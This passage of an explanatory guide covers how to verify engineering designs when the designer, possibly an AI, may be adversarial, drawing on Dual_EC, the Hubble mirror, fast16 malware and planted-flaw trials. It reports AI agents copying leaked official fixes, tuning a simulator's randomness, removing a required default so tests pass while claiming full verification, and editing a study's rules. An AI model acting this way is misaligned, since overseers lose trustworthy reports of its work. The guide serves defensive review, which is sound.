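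Experts raised doubts before and after NIST published the standard. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the dangerous number. Johnson added that *Q* could have been generated more openly, but the NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

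In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST that Dual_EC's outputs were measurably biased. Two Dutch researchers strengthened his attack in May. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly described the possible back door in August 2007, and Bruce Schneier advised against using the algorithm that November. NIST answered that it had no evidence of anyone having the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

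The standard explained how users could generate their own points but recommended against it. Products had to use the published points to receive the government certification that many customers required. A certified product could therefore follow the standard exactly and inherit the suspected flaw. Dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual_EC, and RSA Security made it the default in its widely used BSAFE library. According to a Reuters report that Bernstein and colleagues cite, the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included setting this default.

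To test whether the flaw mattered in practice, the three researchers and several colleagues replaced the points in real libraries with points whose secret number they knew. On a 16-processor cluster, they recovered the generator's state from one encrypted web connection in about two seconds for one version of BSAFE and about an hour for another. The experiment shows what someone with the original *d* could do, but not that anyone has it.

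NIST withdrew its support for Dual_EC after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked NSA documents in September 2013. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reports that the agency dropped the algorithm from a draft the following April. RSA had already removed it from its products, according to iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*. NIST finalised the withdrawal in 2015, a revision that Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) attribute to public concerns about the algorithm's security. The controversy also prompted NIST to review how it develops cryptographic standards.

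The evidence of intent is strong but indirect. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The blocked alternative for *Q* also suggests intent, as does a March 2007 revision that made the back door work in cases where the 2006 version had accidentally disabled it. NIST said the revision was meant to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done so without restoring the back door.

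Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had told NIST that others could use any points they liked. That would be innocent, but it doesn't explain why certified products had to use the NSA's points or why the agency would pay a company to adopt the algorithm. Still, the backdoor is only suspected, because nobody has publicly shown that they know *d*, and Bernstein and colleagues are long-standing critics of the standard.

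A laboratory that tested whether a product followed the standard could not have found this flaw, because following the standard introduced it. It was more useful to ask, as Kelsey did in 2004, where the number came from. A reviewer can ask the same about the bracket's upper temperature limit or vibration level, and should treat "I can't discuss it" as a reason to reject the number.

### AI agents that pass without doing the task

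An AI agent can exploit a loophole without intending harm, because its training rewards passing. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent received full credit without properly completing the intended task. An unearned pass counts as a *violation* only if the record shows that the agent knowingly used a specific way around the task and that this was connected to its score.

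A program first scanned each attempt for warning signs, such as access to a project's version history. One AI model then judged the attempt, and a second tried to overturn the verdict. If the two models disagreed, a third decided. Two of the authors separately labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31. The automated verdict matched theirs on all 31, but these were presumably easier cases.

The largest differences appeared on SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs.

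| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) | 29 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 (4%) |

Most of the violations happened because the benchmark's makers mistakenly included the software projects' later history, which let agents look up the official repair and copy it. The newest models did this much less, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better alignment, because access to the history and the internet may have differed between runs. Violation rates on the other benchmarks were mostly far lower. No model had violations on more than 4% of the compared tasks in MCP Atlas, which tests the use of online tools.

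Some agents exploited the rules without finding an answer key. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program that would beat others in a simulated contest. The simulator's random numbers depended partly on the contents of the competing programs. The agent added a number that didn't affect how its program played, tried 32 values and kept the one whose random numbers gave it the best results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had to make a version field default to "1.0". The existing tests passed only if the field was empty, so the agent removed the default, passed the tests and said it had verified every requirement.

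The study is mainly about software. The task closest to mechanical engineering comes from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, in which agents reconstruct a digital model of an industrial robot from the shapes of its parts. Three models passed by downloading an existing description of the robot. After Luo and colleagues blocked internet access, one of nine new attempts passed, and the judges considered it legitimate. The agents didn't have to design a part that carried a load or lasted for years, so the rates are little evidence of how often an AI designer would exploit a mechanical specification. The results do show that capable models can find gaps in a specification and knowingly use them, without signs of hostility towards the user.

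### How far a better specification helps

Adding "1.2 million fills" to the tank's specification would rule out the 3 mm wall. Some evidence from circuit-board design also suggests that stating the purpose more explicitly helps. In *RAC*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 98 layout tasks. When the models sent only general requirements to automatic layout tools, an average of 74.0% of the boards passed every check. The tools sometimes produced valid geometry but did not preserve the intended relation between parts, such as the placement of a capacitor beside the chip it serves. When the models stated these relations explicitly, the average rose to 90.9%. The study did not look for cheating, and no board was a deliberate attempt to exploit the requirements.

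But the improved tank specification still doesn't mention the water that collects at the bottom of a compressed-air tank. If rust removes 0.1 mm of steel a year, the 5 mm wall will be 3 mm thick after twenty years. Somebody can add lines about rust and vibration from the compressor, but an adversarial designer needs only one gap that nobody thought of. Luo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they repaired a benchmark task. Their first repair blocked the recorded shortcut but left a second copy of the hidden test, which was read in one of seven new attempts.

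An AI may also help write the specification. It could help spot omissions, since it can compare a draft with many published codes in minutes. But if the same AI designs the tank, it could also relax a requirement or supply a wrong number. A company can reduce this risk by letting the AI suggest additional requirements but not delete or weaken existing ones, and by having a person approve every number.

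Having a separate party write the requirements is safer still. The factory's maintenance staff may know nothing about welds, but they can attach a counter to the compressor and find that the tank fills about 5,000 times a month. The separate party also needs enough expertise to question the designer's claims. Kelsey worked for NIST, not the NSA, but in a draft about Dual_EC he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from people including "one of the NSA guys".

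*Hazard analysis* can reveal omissions because it starts with possible harm instead of the list of requirements. For the tank, the harm might be a burst that injures a worker. An engineer works backwards through possible causes, such as excess pressure, rust and a crack in the weld. To assess the crack, the engineer has to ask how often the tank fills. Engineers can still miss a cause, but they can also add protection that works against several causes. For example, they could require a wall tough enough that a crack would leak before the tank could burst. That would protect workers even if the number of fills were wrong, provided somebody noticed the leak.

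A company can also attack its own specification before design work starts. Luo and colleagues describe a project in which one AI agent looked for ways to cheat on benchmark tasks, a second repaired the checks, and a third confirmed that honest solutions still passed. An agent that had only the task description could cheat on 16% of the 1,968 tasks. On one benchmark, the repairs reduced successful attacks from 62% to zero. A buyer could ask an engineer outside the project to sketch tanks that meet every line of the specification but still wouldn't meet the factory's needs.

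Acceptance tests that the buyer withholds from the designer can catch some of the remaining gaps. The buyer should base these tests on the factory's measured use. At one fill every ten seconds, the 3 mm tank would crack after about 50 days, while the 5 mm tank would complete the full 1.2 million fills in 139 days. A test engineer who took 7,300 fills from the flawed specification would stop after about 20 hours and pass both tanks. If an honest design fails a withheld test because of a requirement that nobody wrote down, the buyer should correct the specification rather than blame the designer.

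## Checks that are not independent of the designer

A counter on the tank's compressor provides good evidence because the designer has no influence over the reading. A second calculation of the tank's fatigue life provides much weaker evidence if it starts from the designer's figure of 7,300 fills.

Two events are *independent* if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. For two checks, A and B, of the same design,

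P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses),

where the last term is the chance that B misses a flaw that A has already missed. If the checks are independent, this is simply B's ordinary miss rate. Two checks that each miss 10% of flaws then miss only 1% together. If they share a model, load data or a tool, they may together miss nearly 10%.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Flaws both miss, out of 1,000 |
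|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 90 |

Checkers who never speak to each other can still miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose nine flaws in ten are easy to find and each checker misses 2% of them, while the rest are hard and each checker misses 82%. Each checker then misses 10% of all flaws, but about 6.8% get past both, because most of the flaws that one checker misses are hard. An adversarial designer would try to use only hard flaws, and 67% of those would get past both checkers.

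A company usually can't measure these probabilities before it chooses its checks, but it can look for shared causes of error. In a control protocol, an *independent check* is one whose errors don't come from the same people, data, models or tools as the designer's.

### What a designer and a checker can share

| Shared item | Example for the motor bracket | One way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
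| Requirements and load data | Both use the designer's vibration figure | The checker measures vibration on installed units |
| Software | Both run the same analysis program on the same network | A different program on a separate computer, plus a hand calculation |
| Training data | A copy of the AI model that drew the bracket reviews it | A human reviewer, or a physical measurement |
| Test equipment | The designer's team sets up the vibration table | The buyer calibrates the table with its own sensor |
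| Incentives | The tester's manager has to meet the shipping date | The tester reports to somebody outside the project |

The designer and checker must share some information, because the checker has to know what the bracket is for. Using AI models from two companies removes only part of the overlap in training data, because developers train on much of the same public text.

Duplicate parts are also a poor model for duplicate checks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that physical wear can make hardware failures independent, but that design faults in software are not necessarily independent. Similarly, two copies of the bracket both have the sharp corner because it is part of the design.

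### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer compares the outputs and accepts the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. To be accepted, each had to pass 200 random test cases, which were different for each program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

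Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 tests with multiple failures, about a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

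Some pairs were much worse than the average. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936, including all of those 323. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely have shared none. Other pairs shared no failures, so separate development helped in some cases, but nobody could have identified those pairs without running the tests.

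The shared faults were mostly errors of reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and helped to correct.

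Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and all solved the same problem. But the most experienced real-time programmer also wrote a program with several faults that others had. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not claim that it never works.

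The experiment has become relevant again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started using language models to create many versions from one specification. Several brackets or stress calculations from one model would probably share more mistakes than the students' programs did, since the students at least had different educations, but the 1980s experiment can't show how many more.

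### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in April 1990 and could not focus properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the problem to the 2.4-metre main mirror. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished it too flat towards the edge.

Opticians polish a telescope mirror in many small steps and measure its shape after each one. Perkin-Elmer measured the mirror with a *reflective null corrector*, which uses two small mirrors and a lens to project an optical template of the correct shape. The corrector's lens was 1.3 mm out of position, although the spacing had to be accurate to 0.01 mm.

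Technicians had positioned the lens with a metal rod, using light reflected from the rod's end to locate it. A cap with a small hole covered that end. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken off, and NASA's investigators think the light bounced off the cap instead of the rod. The lens then wouldn't reach its supposed position, so somebody added spacers. The investigators considered this a warning that should have led to a formal review.

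The finished mirror matched the template to better than 0.014 of a wavelength of light, a closer match than the contract required. Its true error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the tolerance. Repeating the measurement could not reveal the error, because Perkin-Elmer used the same faulty device to guide the polishing and to approve the result.

Two other devices did show the error. An *inverse null corrector* imitated a perfect mirror, so the main device should have registered no error when the technicians placed the inverse device underneath. A simpler null corrector, made only of lenses, measured the curvature of the real mirror. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed the first discrepancy on the inverse device's lens spacing and dismissed the second because they considered the simpler device less precise. The investigators later found the inverse device accurate to better than 0.14 of a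 wavelength and the simpler one to better than 0.02, so either could easily have detected an error of 0.4 of a wavelength.

Perkin-Elmer had decided that only the main device could measure to 0.01 of a wavelength, so it planned no independent test of the mirror. De Havilland similarly relied on a single test section for the Comet. Testing the whole telescope at full accuracy would have cost about as much as its optical assembly, but the investigators noted that a much cruder test could have found an error as large as the one in the mirror. When the main risk is a gross error, a rough measurement with separate equipment can be more useful than another precise one with the same equipment.

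NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a second mirror with different methods. Like Perkin-Elmer's mirror, Kodak's matched its own templates to better than 0.014 of a wavelength, and the investigators believed that its shape was correct. NASA chose Perkin-Elmer's mirror for the telescope. Measuring each mirror with the other company's equipment could have revealed that one of the templates was wrong, which comparing each mirror with its own maker's template could not do.

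Perkin-Elmer's quality inspectors were not independent either. They reported to the manager of the telescope project, which was over budget, behind schedule and at risk of cancellation. The company's engineering managers, with the agreement of NASA's project office, kept quality inspectors out of important areas at critical times. According to testimony, Perkin-Elmer's management and design scientists never knew about the contrary results. But Lew Allen, who chaired the inquiry, said that senior personnel had dismissed the results as the product of faulty test equipment (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

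The inquiry treated the failure as a mistake. An adversarial designer who controlled the measuring equipment could cause the same kind of failure deliberately, and the finished part would still match its template. A company should therefore have somebody else assemble and calibrate that equipment, and should require a written explanation from a person outside the project before anyone dismisses a conflicting test result.

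### fast16 and shared simulation software

A tampered simulation program can mislead both an honest designer and an honest checker. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026, updated May 2026) describes malicious software, with core components dating from 2005, that altered the results of high-precision calculations. SentinelLABS is the research group of the security company SentinelOne.

The researchers believe the software was meant for sabotage. Small, systematic errors could slow a research programme, make engineered systems wear out early or even contribute to a catastrophic failure. The strongest candidates for its targets were three software packages from the mid-2000s, used for tasks such as crash testing, structural analysis and environmental modelling.

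Fatigue life is very sensitive to stress, so a program that reported every stress 10% too low could make engineers badly overestimate how long a part will last. The reported numbers would look normal, and the drawing would agree with the analysis.

As of May 2026, SentinelLABS had not identified all the programs fast16 was designed to affect, so it could not say exactly what the sabotage was meant to achieve. It thought the developers were part of a well-funded, long-running programme, probably a government's, but it named no country. It also had not linked the software to any accident or failed project, so there is no public evidence that the sabotage succeeded.

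The researchers argue that verifying the calculations on a separate system would have exposed the changes. That system would have to be one the attack had not reached, because the attackers wanted computers throughout a facility to produce equivalent wrong results. Two engineers in the same facility could have compared their answers and found that they matched.

For the bracket, a separate recalculation would use a different program on a computer outside the company's network, with the inputs typed in from the requirements. A hand calculation also helps, but it may be too rough to expose a 10% error in the stress at a corner. To catch an error that small, an engineer could glue a strain gauge beside the corner, load a real bracket and compare the reading with the simulation at the same spot.

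### The AI-designed stent

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Surgeons insert it compressed and expand it with a balloon. In November 2026, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to improve (*AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, 2026). The metal in the stent's bends stretches permanently during expansion, and too much strain there can damage the stent.

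The agent could set about 1,650 values in the CAD model and run 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. Within small tolerances, the redesigned stent had to stay as wide inside as the original, shorten no more during expansion and use no more metal. The agent lowered a measure of the highest strains by 32%, for $19.44 in model fees. Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser, lowered it by 10% from the same starting design with the same number of simulations, though Starostina and colleagues say an expert might have got a better result from Tosca with a different set-up.

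The simulation left out the first step in using the stent, when a machine squeezes it onto the balloon. To see whether the gains were real, a colleague at the same institute ran one of the agent's earlier designs through a fuller model that included this step and damage to the metal. The agent never had access to that model.

| Measure | Agent's earlier design compared with the original |
|---|---|
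| Highest strains, in the agent's model | 25% lower |
| Highest strains, in the fuller model | 14% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot | 63% lower |
| Share of metal past the damage threshold | 8.6%, up from 7.0% |
| Force needed to squeeze the stent | About 16% higher |

The fuller model confirmed an improvement, but a smaller one. It also revealed disadvantages that the agent's score didn't include, such as neighbouring bends touching when the machine squeezed the stent. The check covered only one design, which wasn't the best one. Both models are simulations of a stent from the same institute, so a physical test would be more independent.

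Starostina and colleagues fixed the simulation set-up, the limits and the scoring before the agent started, and did not let it change them. The limit on how much the stent could shorten during expansion shows why. When they asked the model for an early proposal in several ways, two of the three answers that identified the part as a stent made it longer. Lengthening a stent reduces its percentage shortening with no real benefit, so they set the limit in millimetres.

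### When an AI sets up its own verification

The researchers also let six models write a complete simulation study themselves. The task was to choose the widths of a metal bar so that it would strain as little as possible when pulled. The known best answer is a bar of uniform width. Each model had to describe the material and the load for the simulation software, write the program that read the results, and state the goal and limits.

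| Model | Sessions | Sessions with a set-up that measured the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 9 | 1 |

In five of its nine sessions, Qwen 3.5 never got the starting design to run. These failures were visible, and a fault in how the researchers passed on error messages may have contributed to three of them. In three other sessions, the model reported success on a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing. The errors were a material that could not deform permanently, a pulling force of zero, and a result with no strain.

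Starostina and colleagues conclude that weaker models accept wrong set-ups, although all three of these false successes came from one model. The same model improved a part of the stent by about 10% in two sessions when the researchers supplied the set-up, so it could evidently improve a design without being able to build the test. In another session on that part, it followed a false objection from an AI critic, edited the study's rules and worked on something else. An AI reviewer won't protect a study if the agent can rewrite the study on the reviewer's advice.

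The stronger models' results are encouraging, but they measure skill rather than honesty. A model that is better at writing correct simulations could probably also do a better job of writing one that omits the load most likely to break the part. A company worried about an adversarial designer should therefore not let even the best model define its own test. Someone else should write the files that specify the loads, supports, material data and pass marks, and the AI should have read-only access to them.

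That person can make mistakes too, so the set-up needs its own checks. For the bracket, these could be quick:

- **Forces:** the wall should push back with about 235 N, which is the motor's weight plus five times as much from vibration. A forgotten load would give zero.
- **Known answer:** a wide plate with a small round hole should have a peak stress about three times the stress far from the hole.
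- **Known failure:** the 3 mm plate bends permanently under the vibration load, so a set-up that passes it is wrong.

All three would expose a load of zero, but not a wrong vibration figure that looks plausible, so somebody still has to measure the real vibration.

The company also needs a rule for when checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between them turned the lights red. A design team could likewise hold the release of a part until someone explains the difference. Going with the majority is risky when two of three checks use the same load data, because an error in that data may make both wrong and lead the team to reject the correct result.

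A red team can measure how much two checks overlap. Suppose it plants 200 flaws and each check misses 20. If the checks were independent, both would miss about two of the same flaws, and the chance of their sharing six or more misses would be below 2%. If they share 15, the second check finds only five of the 20 flaws that got past the first. The cause could be shared software, or those flaws could just be hard to find. Either way, the company would probably get more protection by replacing one of the checks with a different kind.

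## How often review, inspection and testing find planted flaws

Researchers have planted flaws in chips, 3D-printed parts and engineering calculations and counted how many the checkers found. Such trials can measure how often a single check works and how much two checks overlap. The best figures come from chips. None of the trials below covers the whole review of a mechanical product.

### Counting hits and false alarms

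Suppose a company wants to know how well its reviewers check brackets. An organiser mixes 400 sound drawings with 40 that contain planted flaws and 40 that contain accidental errors from the company's records. Each accidental error matches a planted flaw in size and effect, for example two inside corners that are both 2 mm too tight. The reviewers then check all 480 drawings as usual.

| Drawings | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
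|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with planted flaws | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| 40 with honest errors | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| 400 sound | 20 | 380 | 5% |

The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of flawed designs that reviewers flag. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound designs they flag. A trial needs to measure both, because a reviewer who flagged every design would have a perfect detection rate.

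Comparing the planted flaws with honest errors shows whether the red team gained anything by choosing where to put its flaws. If the reviewers had caught 60% of both, a planted flaw would be no harder to find than an ordinary mistake of the same size. The 20-point gap suggests that the red team found places where the reviewers look less carefully, but with only 40 drawings of each kind, the gap could be due to chance.

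The organiser should count a planted flaw as found only if the reviewer flags the flaw itself. If the planted flaw is a tight corner, a reviewer might reject the drawing over a missing bolt size and never notice the corner. The designer would then add the bolt size and resubmit the drawing with the corner unchanged.

One in six drawings in this trial has a flaw. Reviewers would probably notice how common flaws are and look harder than usual. Rarer flaws make the trial more realistic but also more expensive. At one planted flaw per 100 drawings, 40 flaws would require 4,000 drawings.

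### Twenty-nine out of twenty-nine

Aerospace companies have a standard way to decide how many flaws an inspector must find. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an article from the standards organisation ASTM, explains that an inspector may have to show, with 95% confidence, that they find at least 90% of cracks of a given size. In the usual test, they examine 29 such cracks and pass if they find all 29.

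The number comes from asking how often a weaker inspector would pass by luck. Somebody who finds exactly 90% of cracks would find 29 in a row with probability

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%,

and anybody worse would do so less often. With 28 cracks the probability is 5.2%, just over the 5% that the rule allows. The same calculation gives the number of flaws for other detection rates.

| Detection rate to support, with 95% confidence | Flaws to find without a miss |
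|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

An inspector who misses one crack may be given 17 more to find. Finding all of them brings the total to 45 out of 46, which ASTM says supports the same claim. But the second chance makes the test slightly easier to pass by luck. An inspector with a true rate of 90% has a 7.2% chance of passing at either stage, so confidence in the whole procedure is about 93%. Good inspectors can also fail, since one who finds 97% of cracks has only a 41% chance of passing at the first attempt.

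The result applies only to the type and size of flaw tested, because larger cracks are easier to find. Engineers can instead test many sizes and fit a curve of detection rate against crack length. According to the crack-growth site AFGROW, many organisations, including the US Air Force, prefer the curve, while NASA has used the fixed-size test to qualify its vendors' inspections. NASA has also published guidance, including a check on false alarms, for trials with fewer than 29 flawed specimens.

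In a design review, the equivalent of crack length is how far the design departs from a safe one. Reviewers who find 29 corners with a 1 mm radius haven't shown they would find one with a 2 mm radius, which might still shorten the bracket's life. The organiser should therefore plant the smallest flaw that would do real harm. The 29 trials also have to be independent. A reviewer who has just found ten tight corners will look at the corners first on the next drawing, so the organiser should spread the flaws out and mix in other kinds.

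### Altered chips at four sizes

The closest thing to a full red-team exercise on finished hardware is a 2023 German study by Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues, described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. They examined chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), where a smaller number means finer circuitry.

The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, made small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the hardware. The defenders didn't know what he had changed or where. They took several thousand electron-microscope images of the chips' lowest layers, lined them up with the files, and used software to compare the two, one *standard cell* at a time. A standard cell is a small block of circuitry that carries out a logical operation.

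The defenders found 37 of the 40 changes (92.5%). They found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nm but missed three at 28 nm, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. If all 40 changes were equally hard to find, the statistical method used for crack inspection would support a detection rate of at least about 82%. Ruhr University Bochum reports that a cleaner room and a microscope built for chips could improve detection.

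The software also flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million. That is only one cell in 3,000, but false flags outnumbered the real changes by more than 13 to one. Someone would have to check each flagged cell before accusing a factory of tampering.

The result depends on the defenders having a trusted layout, so it applies to a dishonest factory but not to a designer who puts a trojan in the layout itself.

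### Altered 3D-printing files

Sturm's Virginia Tech dissertation, *Cyber-Physical Security for Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2020), tested whether people notice a flaw in a part they are making. The participants were 21 engineering students from a 3D printing course, in five groups. Each group designed a standard sample for strength testing, checked the file on a laboratory computer, printed the part, measured it and pulled it until it broke. The computer secretly added a small internal cavity to each group's file. The cavity weakened the sample in four groups and was in a harmless place in the fifth.

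| Check | Groups that noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| Looking at the file on screen | 0 of 5 |
| Watching the whole print | 1 of the 2 that did so |
| Measuring the finished part | 0 of 5 |
| Pulling the part until it broke | All 4 with a weakened part |

The group that saw a "divot" during printing assumed that the printer had later filled it in. After the breaking test, two of the four groups blamed the fact that printed parts are weaker in some directions. The other two found the cavity on the broken surface and blamed the printer. Nobody suspected an attack, so the breaking test would score four out of four for detecting flaws but zero for correctly diagnosing sabotage.

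Five groups are too few to give a precise rate. Even if groups like these noticed the cavity on screen 45% of the time, all five would miss it about 5% of the time. The students also had no training in this kind of attack. Sturm intended this because he thought most people who operate such printers have none either. He notes that a more thorough look with the software's repair tool would have revealed the cavity.

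The breaking test worked because the students pulled the samples to failure and had an idea of how strong the samples should be. In separate tests on nylon samples, the cavity made permanent deformation begin at a 14% lower load. A loss of that size would reduce the bracket's safety factor only from 2.4 to about 2.1, so the weakened part would pass a test that stopped at the specified load.

A simple check sometimes finds a flaw that standard checks miss. Measuring and weighing the nylon samples didn't reveal the cavity, but Sturm, Williams and colleagues report in *Cyber-Physical Vulnerabilities in Additive Manufacturing Systems* that holding a sample up to a light showed a dark patch. This worked only because the sample was thin (3.2 mm).

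Software can now do the on-screen check much better than the students did. *AVOID* (2025) describes a program that searches 3D-printing files for hidden cavities and estimates how much each would weaken the part. Across thousands of files, it found 97.7% of the cavities, and 98.1% of the cavities it reported were real. Each file contained several cavities, so the share of correct reports would be lower in a factory where almost every file is clean. The program looks only for cavities, so it would miss other flaws, such as a corner that is too sharp.

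### Checks of engineering calculations

For decades, structural engineers have studied how well they find each other's mistakes. *Human error in structural reliability IV* reports a survey in which practising engineers checked wind-load calculations for a low frame. The researchers had planted several errors in the calculations, and they compared the engineers' success at finding each error with its size, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. They concluded that existing mathematical models of checking were too simple.

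Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, compared self-checking, a detailed check by another person, and a quick overview. They found that fairly simple models could describe parts of the checking process. But their data on self-checking came from students reassessing their exam answers, and they call the results preliminary. Their models are therefore a weak basis for estimating how often a professional would catch a planted flaw.

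Savoie ran a more controlled trial for his 2010 MIT thesis, *Human detection of computer simulation mistakes in engineering experiments*. He gave 54 engineers a computer simulation of a device with seven settings, each with two options, and asked them to find the best combination. He didn't tell them that the simulation contained a mistake. Half of the engineers changed one setting at a time. The others followed a more efficient plan that changed several settings between runs.

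About half of the engineers who changed one setting at a time found the mistake, but only 1 of the 27 who used the efficient plan, which changes several settings together, did. This is probably because engineers can predict the effect of a single change and are surprised when the simulation gives a different result, whereas the effect of several changes at once is hard to predict. Independent raters judged that engineers on the efficient plan were less likely to look surprised when the odd result appeared. Engineers who knew more about the subject did better under both plans, but even a large advantage in knowledge did not make up for the difficulty of the efficient plan.

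Savoie tested one device with one mistake, so the rates may not apply to other devices or mistakes. The finding still complicates the advice to look for hidden triggers by testing random combinations of conditions, because combinations make it harder for a person to notice an implausible result. A test engineer can first change one condition at a time, writing down the expected result before each run, and then try random combinations.

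Interviews give a rougher idea of which errors a whole design office misses. ASEE Prism's *Blinded by the Byte* describes conversations with 35 structural engineers from ten firms, who recalled 71 errors and how they were found. Nearly a fifth were found only in the field. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) reports a similar share, 14 of 87 design problems, probably from an overlapping set of interviews. In 39 cases, someone other than the person who made the mistake found it, which supports having a second reader.

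These proportions are not miss rates, because nobody can recall an error that is still undiscovered. The engineers may also have preferred to talk about other people's mistakes, as STRUCTURE magazine points out. All of the errors were unintentional, so they are weak evidence about flaws that somebody tried to hide.

### Detectors of malicious circuit code

Circuit code is easier to test at scale because software can plant and check thousands of flaws. *TrojanLoC* used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write four malicious versions of each of about 4,000 sound circuits, one for every effect in the Trust-Hub taxonomy. The researchers removed comments and variable names that would have revealed the trojans.

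Their detector uses a language model trained on circuit code to turn each circuit into a list of numbers. A smaller program then learns which lists belong to malicious circuits. On 4,407 circuits held back from training, the best versions found at least 99% of the trojans, and about 99% of their flags were correct. The detector needs no trusted copy of the circuit.

The detector was less accurate at picking out the malicious lines, with an *F1 score* of 0.88 to 0.89. This score combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 only if both are perfect. The detector can also rank lines by how suspicious they look. The real trojan lines were usually in the top 3% to 5%, so a reviewer could start there.

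About 80% of the circuits in the collection contained trojans, so a program that always answered "trojan" would have been right about 80% of the time. One older detector was right in only 27% of cases, and another in 80%, no better than that program. Scores on one collection can therefore be a poor guide to scores on another. The new detector also had an advantage because it was trained and tested on flaws written by the same AI model.

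*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) presents LoRD, a detector written for a Cadence contest with ten known types of trojan. LoRD looks for trojans after software has translated the code into individual logic gates, which mixes the malicious parts with the rest. It uses hand-written rules for the pattern of gates that each type leaves behind and, like *TrojanLoC*, needs no trusted copy.

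The contest's final test had 60 hidden circuits, 40 with a trojan and 20 without.

| | LoRD | Average of the top five teams |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for picking out the trojan's gates | 0.957 | 0.886 |
| Clean circuits correctly classified | 95% (19 of 20) | 70% |

LoRD flagged all 40 malicious circuits and processed the whole set in under a minute. It also wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean circuits, which every team in the contest also got wrong. With so few clean circuits, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%.

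These scores are for trojans whose designs the contest had published. Nader Tehrani and colleagues chose their rules and thresholds by studying labelled examples, so LoRD may well miss an eleventh type that leaves a different pattern. Detectors generally do worse on flaws made with the detector in mind, so both sets of results probably overstate how well these detectors would work against an adversarial designer.

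### When sabotage is rare

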